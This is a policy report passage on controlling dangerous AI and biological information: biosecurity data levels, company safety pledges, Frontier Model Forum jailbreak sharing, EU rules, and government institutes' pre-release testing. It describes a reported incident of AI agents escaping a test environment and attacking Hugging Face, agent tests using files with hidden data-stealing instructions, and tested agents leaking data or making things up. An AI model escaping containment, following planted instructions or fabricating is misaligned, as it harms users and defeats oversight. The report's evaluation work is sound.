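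If a foreign university asked to use the data for vaccine research, its scientists would have to prove their identity, sign an agreement limiting them to a stated project, and obtain approval for that use. They would send in their code, and reviewers would screen the output for dangerous sequences or instructions before releasing it. The scientists would never receive a copy of the data. The proposal leaves open who would vouch for a foreign applicant and which country's courts would handle a broken agreement. In the version published in *Science*, which Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes, the researchers urge governments not to let biosecurity concerns exclude scientists from "less wealthy institutions or nations". User fees could exclude these scientists unless someone waives them.

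A company that wants to train a commercial model on the data faces the same checks. Much of American research oversight binds only institutions that take government grants, but Bloomfield and colleagues want their rules to cover everyone. The company would train its model inside the environment, which would need far more computing power than systems built for health records. The proposal is unclear about what the company could take out afterwards. It would bar the export of weights from models trained on high-hazard data, but it also describes safety tests that a developer must pass before extracting a model. If the export ban applies to BDL-3, the company could use the model only inside somebody else's system.

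### What the researchers at Asilomar endorsed

Bloomfield and colleagues cite an international group of more than 100 researchers who endorsed data controls at the 50th-anniversary Asilomar conference. The statement these researchers endorsed is broader than the framework and dates from mid-2025, before the five levels were published. Axios wrongly reported in February 2026 that they had endorsed the framework itself.

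The anniversary meeting brought together 300 people from six continents in February 2025, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The statement that ended the 1975 conference became the blueprint for the NIH's safety guidelines, but the 2025 meeting produced no common statement. Participants instead spent three months drafting 27 "entreaties", each needing support from at least a tenth of attendees. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* puts the threshold at 30 named authors or endorsers.

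The entreaty *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* calls for guidelines and regulations, incentives to follow them, and harmonised rules between countries. The biologist Yana Bromberg led it with Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman, and its industry authors include Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Raphael Townshend, chief executive of Atomic AI. It discusses safeguards such as tiered access, audits of AI systems and screening of orders for synthetic biological molecules, but says many of these still need to be developed or properly evaluated. It also suggests a set of "data access levels", although Rice University describes these as a way to sort AI models, rather than datasets, by risk.

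The entreaty is a recommendation. Researchers who signed it did not promise to withhold their own data, and their signatures could not bind a university, journal or government. If all of them attended the meeting, they made up about a third of the participants. That is substantial support, but it came from people who had chosen to spend several days discussing the future of biotechnology, so it is weak evidence of what virologists in general would accept.

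### Data already public, and data needed in an outbreak

Much pathogen data is already online, which is the most obvious objection to these controls. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who signed the Asilomar statement, agrees that trying to remove it would probably be futile and could harm the public health systems that rely on it. But she argues that most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet, so controls on new data could still work. Pannu, speaking to Axios, also argues for precautions. She does not claim to know when the worst case might happen, but says that people keep misjudging how fast AI will improve and that society should guard against the largest risks anyway.

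Both replies hold only if new data adds a good deal to what models can learn from old data. That seems plausible for large functional datasets, which are expensive and still scarce. If better models can extract the same knowledge from public sequences, the controls will produce a shorter delay and burden honest researchers for little benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that measure the effect of including or excluding particular kinds of data. These experiments should come before the strictest rules, though laboratories may publish more data in the meantime.

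*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic, argues that much of the early research on how the new coronavirus entered cells and evaded antibodies might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4 under the proposed levels. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and companies used early data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Even a short delay at that stage could have slowed vaccines and diagnostic tests.

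Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw this and recommend lifting restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The critic, who otherwise admires the proposal, doubts that an expert panel could invoke the exception in time, because in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. An automatic exception would be faster. Restrictions could, for example, lapse when health authorities report an outbreak, unless the panel objects within a day or two. But a mistaken release would be permanent, and the data would concern a virus recently found to spread among people. The panel would have to decide in advance which kinds of data vaccine developers need immediately and which could stay in a secure environment that developers can access quickly.

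### Journals, repositories and careers

Many journals expect biologists to deposit their data in a public repository so that others can check the work. A laboratory with BDL-3 data could not do this, so journals would have to accept a deposit in a secure environment and give referees access to it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels would limit normal data sharing, but they give journals no specific role.

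Repositories would need to change too. In an account recorded by the National Academies, Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, which hosts research data from many fields, said its staff check every submission for sensitive content. When they decline one, they refer the researchers to a repository with stricter access. Gibson described Dryad as the only general repository that reviews what it publishes, so a researcher it turns away could post the same file on a less careful site. National rules can't fully close this gap, because the main public sequence databases in the United States, Europe and Japan routinely exchange records, and a record that one accepts is soon available from the others.

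Career incentives are another obstacle. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the same Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, says these committees took years to start valuing openly released software and would mostly give no credit for a release behind access controls. The academic was discussing AI tools, but committees would presumably treat restricted datasets no better. A secure repository could preserve each dataset's original date in a public, citable record, as Breit preserved the dates of withheld physics papers, but this would help researchers' careers only if promotion committees counted it.

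Bloomfield and colleagues also want the controls to cover scientists who take no government money, which requires a law. In the United States, a law that stopped a privately funded laboratory from publishing its own measurements might raise the First Amendment problems that Mark and Scher describe for research papers. A funder could avoid much of this problem by making secure storage a condition of its grants. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the NIH or its foreign equivalents might have to start with grant conditions if legislators are slow, even though these would not cover privately funded work.

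### Countries that do not adopt the levels

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise researchers could move their work to the most permissive country.

A laboratory that stayed outside the scheme would do less damage with biological data than with some other kinds of high-risk information, because it would release only the data it had measured itself, not a finished model. Anyone who wanted to release the rest would have to repeat expensive experiments. This protection is weaker for the most studied viruses, since several laboratories may measure the same properties and any one of them could publish.

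The proposal predicts that countries will cooperate because none gains from the spread of dangerous biological capabilities. It cites earlier responses to biological weapons and the Human Genome Project as precedents. Neither is very reassuring, because states have broken the Biological Weapons Convention, as the biologist Yousif Shamoo noted at a Rice University discussion of the anniversary summit, and the genome project was an agreement to share data quickly rather than restrict it. Luis Campos, the historian who helped organise the summit, has presented its work at a workshop with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen, but this does not commit China to restricting data.

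American policy also favours wider access. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* calls such data especially important for realising AI's potential. The White House's Genesis Mission, which began in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. A government could use a trusted research environment both to pool its data and to restrict a small part of it. But officials who want results quickly have little reason to start with the restricted data, which needs the most expensive safeguards.

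### Adoption by December 2026

No government, funder or repository appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels as of December 2026. In July, *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, noted that nobody had systematically used checks on users' institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity, although neighbouring fields have such checks. In August, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, still treated the governance of biological data as a matter for recommendations.

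Managed access to the models themselves has moved a little further. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) one month before the data levels appeared. The framework matches checks on users to the risk of the tool. Its four levels range from no checks to documentation of each project and oversight by the user's institution. A developer can keep a risky model on its own servers and monitor its use instead of releasing the weights. Yassif reports that NTI plans a platform to demonstrate the approach, and that CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is already working on managed access. These efforts cover only tools whose developers agree to take part, and a developer who declines can still train a model on any public data.

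## Company pledges to share and withhold information, and the companies that refused

All the largest American developers of frontier models have at some point promised to protect their model weights, test for dangers or tell others what they find. Like the managed access that NTI proposes for biological tools, these promises cover only the developers that make them. Some are more binding than others. Companies' 2023 commitments to the White House carry no penalty for breaking them, while a 2025 agreement between six companies sets rules for how they may use each other's secrets. The European Union's Code of Practice is also optional, but companies that decline to sign it must still obey the underlying law.

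### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. Two of the commitments concern high-risk information. The companies agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased model weights, but this did not bar them from publishing their weights.

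Breaches of the first promise would be hard to prove either, since a company can work toward sharing information for years without sharing any. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so, read literally, it exempted every model the seven companies were then offering. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

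In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

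The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. Membership may not be the cause, because the six are also large developers that publish a lot about their models.

All 16 companies got the information-sharing point for belonging to a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether anyone shared information about risks there. Only seven companies belonged to a forum that clearly shared such information, and nine showed that they shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute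 test their models. The companies averaged about 53% across the four indicators, but nearly half of those points came from joining the consortium.

Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on weight security. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is possible given the individual scores.

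These figures measure disclosure, not security. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero also mostly do not develop models. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators by publishing something about its precautions, so companies did not have to stay completely silent. The White House had not set up private checks either, so no one outside a company that published nothing could tell whether it was protecting its weights.

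### What six companies agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement covering three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or tamper with a model, and clues about who is behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or developing biological weapons. The agreement allows companies to share this information but does not oblige them to.

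It also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. If a tester at Google found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, Google could pass it to the other five companies, and each could try it on its own model, train the model to resist it and watch for customers who use it. None of them could use the report to improve its model in ways unrelated to safety.

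Sharing makes a leak more likely. If each of the six companies independently has a 5% chance of leaking the jailbreak, the chance that at least one does is about 26%, compared with 5% if Google tells nobody. The added risk is probably worth accepting for a flaw the others can fix within days. It is harder to justify for detailed instructions on eliciting a weapons capability from a model, because an attacker could use them for as long as a model with that capability was available to download.

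The evidence that companies use the agreement comes almost entirely from the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could have legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum added that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no count of reports, no example of an attack prevented and no indication of which members contributed most. Bloomberg reported a more specific case in April 2026, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to compare signs of distillation by Chinese developers.

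Outsiders get little from this channel. A university researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it to each developer but does not receive the members' reports. The Forum's founding mandate covers governments and other stakeholders as well as companies, but by May 2026 the Forum had opened the exchange only to its six members. It was still working on extending the exchange to other frontier developers and exploring what it might share with governments. Its director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress in June to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). New institutions would take longer to build, but Meserole also runs one of the existing channels.

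### Where competition law draws the line

The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are most suspicious when competitors agree on prices or output. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement treats sharing technical information about threats as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as long as companies leave out prices, costs, customers, output and business plans.

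The Forum's agreement fits this pattern, since competitors can learn little about next year's products from a jailbreak or a sign of an intrusion. Sharing a test result is more awkward, because a company that warns its rivals that an unreleased model has become very good at finding software flaws also gives them a clue about what it will soon sell. Meserole told Congress that companies needed clearer guidance on what antitrust law and export controls let them share. Export controls may cover technical details in a warning about a dangerous capability.

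Agreements to withhold information are legally much riskier than agreements to share it. A single company may limit access to its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but if several companies agree to delay their models, a court may treat that as competitors restricting output. This became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing legal protections, including an American law on joint research, would only partly cover such an agreement.

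Amodei wanted a limited antitrust exemption for safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that his company, Anthropic and Google did not need one for the safety talks they had been holding for weeks (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had requested a meeting by mid-September (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg story in an Argentine newspaper). This suggests either that the legal risk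 was holding up little of what the companies wanted to do, or that they preferred to seek a broader exemption in public.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published competition experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had refused to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids led to dangerous work, but the Court rejected that defence. On this reading, a judge could not excuse a cartel of AI developers merely because a slower pace would be safer.

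Guidance would reassure companies without fully protecting them. In it, the agencies explain how they intend to use their discretion, and courts may find it persuasive, but a customer or smaller rival could still sue. The companies would have a much better defence if a government ordered the delay, because each would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its competitors. Competition law gives companies considerable freedom to warn each other but much less to hold something back together, as Szilard wanted the physics laboratories to do in 1939.

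### The European Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is in this category. Companies must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them.

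Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to show companies how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can sign the code to demonstrate compliance. Signatories with the most capable models must give the Commission's AI Office a document setting out how they identify and control severe risks. Companies call these documents safety frameworks.

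The Code's safety and security chapter is more specific than the White House commitments. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders and its own staff, and keep protecting the weights until it deletes or publishes them. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. Once it learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. More detailed reports follow.

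The Frontier Model Forum has warned that tight deadlines can produce unreliable reports if regulators expect a company to have already found the cause of an incident. The Code partly avoids this problem by accepting a first report before the investigation is complete. The Forum has also warned that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a near miss could trigger a legal duty to report it. A regulator could reduce this effect by defining reportable incidents narrowly, but it would then hear about fewer near misses.

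Companies' published frameworks give some indication of the quality of information a regulator might receive. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%. The standard was demanding for a young industry, and the scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a regulator cannot enforce vague commitments, such as a promise to act "as appropriate".

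They also found that several companies judge their own risks relative to those of their competitors. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, others may decide that their own similar models add little extra risk and relax their controls. A holdout could therefore weaken restraints at companies that had agreed to them, even without leaking any of those companies' secrets.

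### Meta's refusal and the Commission's reply

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it supported. It called the Code's copyright rules an overreach, so its objection had little to do with dangerous information.

Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also predicted that Europe's approach would hold back the development of frontier models there. He did not identify specific measures in his short statement. Some companies that signed had similar concerns. Google said it was concerned that some requirements might expose trade secrets or slow the release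 of models in Europe.

The Commission replied that signing was voluntary. A company could show that it met its legal duties in another way, but it should expect more requests for information because the AI Office would know less about its methods. Signatories would have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith.

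Meta's complaint about uncertainty is weaker than its complaint about scope, because a company outside the Code still has to satisfy the same law, with less guidance on what will count as enough. On scope, if the Code does require more than the Act, Meta should be able to comply at lower cost by following the Act alone. But the Commission has suggested that companies outside the Code compare their own measures with it, which could turn an optional document into the expected standard. Even so, the Code's separate chapters weaken Meta's case for refusing all of it, since Meta could have accepted the duties on security and incidents and rejected the rest, as xAI did.

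For the first year, the Commission could do little about a refusal. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, including by accessing its source code. It can then order the provider to fix the problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider that breaks its duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also fine a provider for a misleading answer to a request. At the end of 2026 these powers were only months old, and it was not yet clear how hard the Commission would press a company that had not signed.

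American states have also begun to legislate. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines may encourage developers to word their frameworks cautiously, since a company is less likely to violate one that promises little.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had refused the European Code, pitched the idea at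 a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then wrote the text.

The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which also commits the companies to meet and "establish standards and best practices".

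None of the four layers requires a company to warn a competitor or a government about a danger, or to protect its weights from theft. Information passes from the company's staff and auditor to its own board. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord names no common auditor or shared method of testing, so each company can choose who checks it and presumably how. In his September essay, Amodei had asked for more, including continuing access for outside evaluators to a company's systems and training, much as employees have.

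Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and its text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn its steps into law. Basu (2026), in Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to the companies to "police yourselves". The accord is still more specific about who inside a company should answer for safety than the 2023 commitments were. An outsider could easily check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee, but not whether it has kept a promise to "work toward" sharing.

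Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments, joined the Forum and signed the European Code, so a general objection to safety rules seems an unlikely reason for not signing. No foreign developer and no university signed.

### What it cost to stay out

The large American developers sort themselves differently under each arrangement.

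| Company | 2023 commitments | Forum agreement, 2025 | European Code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Not a member | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |

Companies faced no penalty for staying out of the 2023 commitments, or for signing them and then disclosing very little, as Apple did, judging by its score. When a company can sign a pledge and ignore it without consequence, a government learns little from the signature about what the company will do. The 2026 accord has the same weakness so far. Microsoft and Amazon may lose some influence over the standards that the signatories write together, which would matter more if Congress later made those standards law.

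More immediately, a company outside the Forum does not receive the warnings. This gives companies a reason to join without a regulator having to impose one. But withholding warnings also leaves the public less safe, because attackers who find that six companies have blocked a jailbreak can try it on a seventh that was not warned. The Forum's plan to share with developers outside its membership would protect more people but give those developers less reason to accept the agreement's restrictions. One compromise would be to send outsiders urgent warnings about flaws and reserve the more detailed material for companies that sign.

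Only the European refusal could cost a company much, and most of that cost would come from the Act. Meta faces the same maximum fine as Google if it breaks its legal duties, and it also has the extra work of proving compliance in its own way. A company can avoid the duties by keeping a model out of the EU, but it then loses its European customers. Unlike the three voluntary arrangements, the Act can also apply to a Chinese developer that has signed nothing, if it offers its model in the EU. If that developer has already published the weights, the Commission can fine it and order the model off the European market, but cannot recall the copies.

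## Government testing institutes and the results they share

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, most of which are American. It cannot demand access to a company's model, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act, and without access it has no results to share. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them.

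### What the institutes do

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 as a directorate of a government department. The technology secretary replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, saying in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the new name fitted what most people would expect such a body to do. In May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

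Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Evaluators may measure what a model can do, look for bad behaviour such as lying, or assess a company's safety procedures (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Measuring capabilities produces most of the high-risk information, because the tester has to get the model to attempt harmful tasks.

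### How a result travels

The company decides which unreleased model the institute can test, and when. Testers do not need the model's weights because they can query it on the company's servers, but they still learn about a product that competitors have not seen. Because access is voluntary, a company that suspects the institute of leaking information can withhold its next model.

During the evaluation, the institute also needs to keep its test questions secret from the company. If a developer trains a model on them, the score will no longer measure what the testers wanted to know. CAISSI and Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely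 distributed ones.

The company needs the detailed findings, including the prompts that got past its safeguards, because only it can retrain the model or change its filters. A computer scientist at the British institute told The Star that developers try to fix the problems and report back. These exchanges are routine because the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

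Ministers need to know how serious a danger is and how soon it might reach the public. They have little use for the prompts used in an attack, and every extra copy could leak. Officials close to a government may come under pressure over what they find. Two former US officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

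Finally, the institute may publish a summary. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. It found that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That figure could help a hospital decide how quickly to replace old software without giving attackers a method.

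CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which leaves outsiders little basis for judging its work. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months.

Even a full test record can be misleading. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that testing whole systems or groups of agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots, introduces many more sources of variation. A second institute can catch some errors by repeating a test, which is a practical reason to share methods and results across borders.

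### The international network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with a meeting in San Francisco led by the United States. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), they agreed to share research findings, results from domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate". This wording lets each member decide what to withhold.

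In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The members completed their first best-practice guidance when they met in Seoul in July 2026. At that time, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the US as a member.

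The US has been less visible in the network's joint tests. An exercise published in February 2025 examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. An Australian government page, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), lists nine participants, which are all the network's members except the US. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the next exercise, lists the same nine. The American and British institutes had worked closely together outside these exercises. In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release.

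The later exercise tested AI agents, and the network published its first results in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. For fraud and leaks, the participants took 158 tasks from public datasets, half on each risk, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. Participants translated the dataset tasks from English into eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean.

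Two models acted as agents, one large with closed weights and one smaller with open weights. Each could plan, call software tools and then answer. The tools only simulated actions, so an agent that decided to send money to a criminal moved no real money. Some tasks came from a malicious user. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file containing hidden instructions to steal data. In a third group nobody intended harm, but a careless agent could still cause it. For example, a user might ask the agent to post messages from a file without noticing that one contained a password.

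An agent passed the password task if it left the password out or asked the user what to do. It failed if it posted the password, but also if it refused the whole request, since an agent that refuses everything is useless. Two further models judged each attempt, and people then checked the full record. The testers calculated two figures:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as passes ÷ all tasks

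discrepancy rate = tasks on which a person and the judging model disagreed ÷ tasks that people could assess

The second figure matters because institutes want to use models to judge thousands of attempts. If the judges misread Telugu, for example, a low failure rate in that language might reflect bad judging instead of safe behaviour.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that agents in the joint exercise had difficulty handling sensitive data safely, even during ordinary work. Some failed to recognize how sensitive the data was or who would see it, and others made things up. Human and automated judges sometimes disagreed because they interpreted a task or its context differently. Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller follow-up with more realistic tasks to study these problems.

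The exercise helped institutes compare methods, which Seah and colleagues say mattered more than the scores. However, it required little trust, because the report identifies the models only as A, B, C and D, and most of the tasks were already public. Countries can cooperate on tests like these for years without learning whether any country would disclose a dangerous result about an unreleased model.

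### What to share, withhold or decide case by case

Thurnherr proposes a way to make that decision. Thurnherr assumes that the British and American institutes know more than the rest of the network because they have better access to frontier developers. Sharing could build trust, help other institutes do useful work and bring national standards closer together. It could also expose company secrets or help a rival or criminal if the information leaked.

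An official would first ask whether sharing the information has any of these benefits, then whether the information might be proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. Broadly, if the answer to both risk questions is no, the institute shares the information with the network. If an answer is unclear, it decides case by case. If either answer is clearly yes, the institute withholds the information from the network but might still give it to a trusted ally.

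| Treatment | Information | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Little risk to companies or security |
| Decide case by case | Early safety research, detailed evaluation methods, forecasts of capabilities, evaluation results after a model's release | Other institutes could use it, but some details could help an attacker or upset a developer |
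| Withhold for now | Evaluation results before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other company secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | A leak could help competitors or thieves |

Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased model on a simulated company network. The model breaks in and takes control of the whole network in 6 of 20 attempts. No earlier model has done this even once. In one attempt, it also finds a previously unknown flaw in a widely used program.

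Under Thurnherr's scheme, the institute could immediately share its general standard for testing attacks, such as how many attempts to allow and what counts as full control. It would withhold the score until release, and could then reconsider how much of the score and the test record to share. Sharing the detailed method would need a separate decision at any stage.

The scheme has no entry for the software flaw. The institute should tell the program's maker, since the other institutes cannot write the patch, and should do so at once rather than wait for the AI model's release.

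Sharing with one ally is also much less risky than sharing with the whole network. If every holder independently has a 5% chance of leaking the test record, the chance of a leak is about 10% when only the company and the British institute have it, 14% when the American institute has it too, and 43% when the company and all ten network members have it. The 5% figure is only illustrative, but the comparison supports Thurnherr's preference for bilateral sharing when information is very sensitive.

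Withholding the score is a problem because other countries most need a warning before release. The institute could tell them that models able to take over a company network may arrive within months, without naming the company or describing the test. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share such a forecast. Members might guess which developer built the model, since only a few could have, but the warning would not show an attacker how to take over a network. It would give governments time to patch their systems, which seems worth the commercial risk.

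Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and that officials would need to update them often. The scheme gives heavy weight to companies' risks because the institutes depend on companies' goodwill for access. There would be less reason to do so if a law required companies to provide that access. The paper also warns that the American and British institutes could lose their information advantage. In 2026, American policy put the British institute's advantage at risk.

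### The dispute over who tests first

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time in September, when it did not provide the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1.

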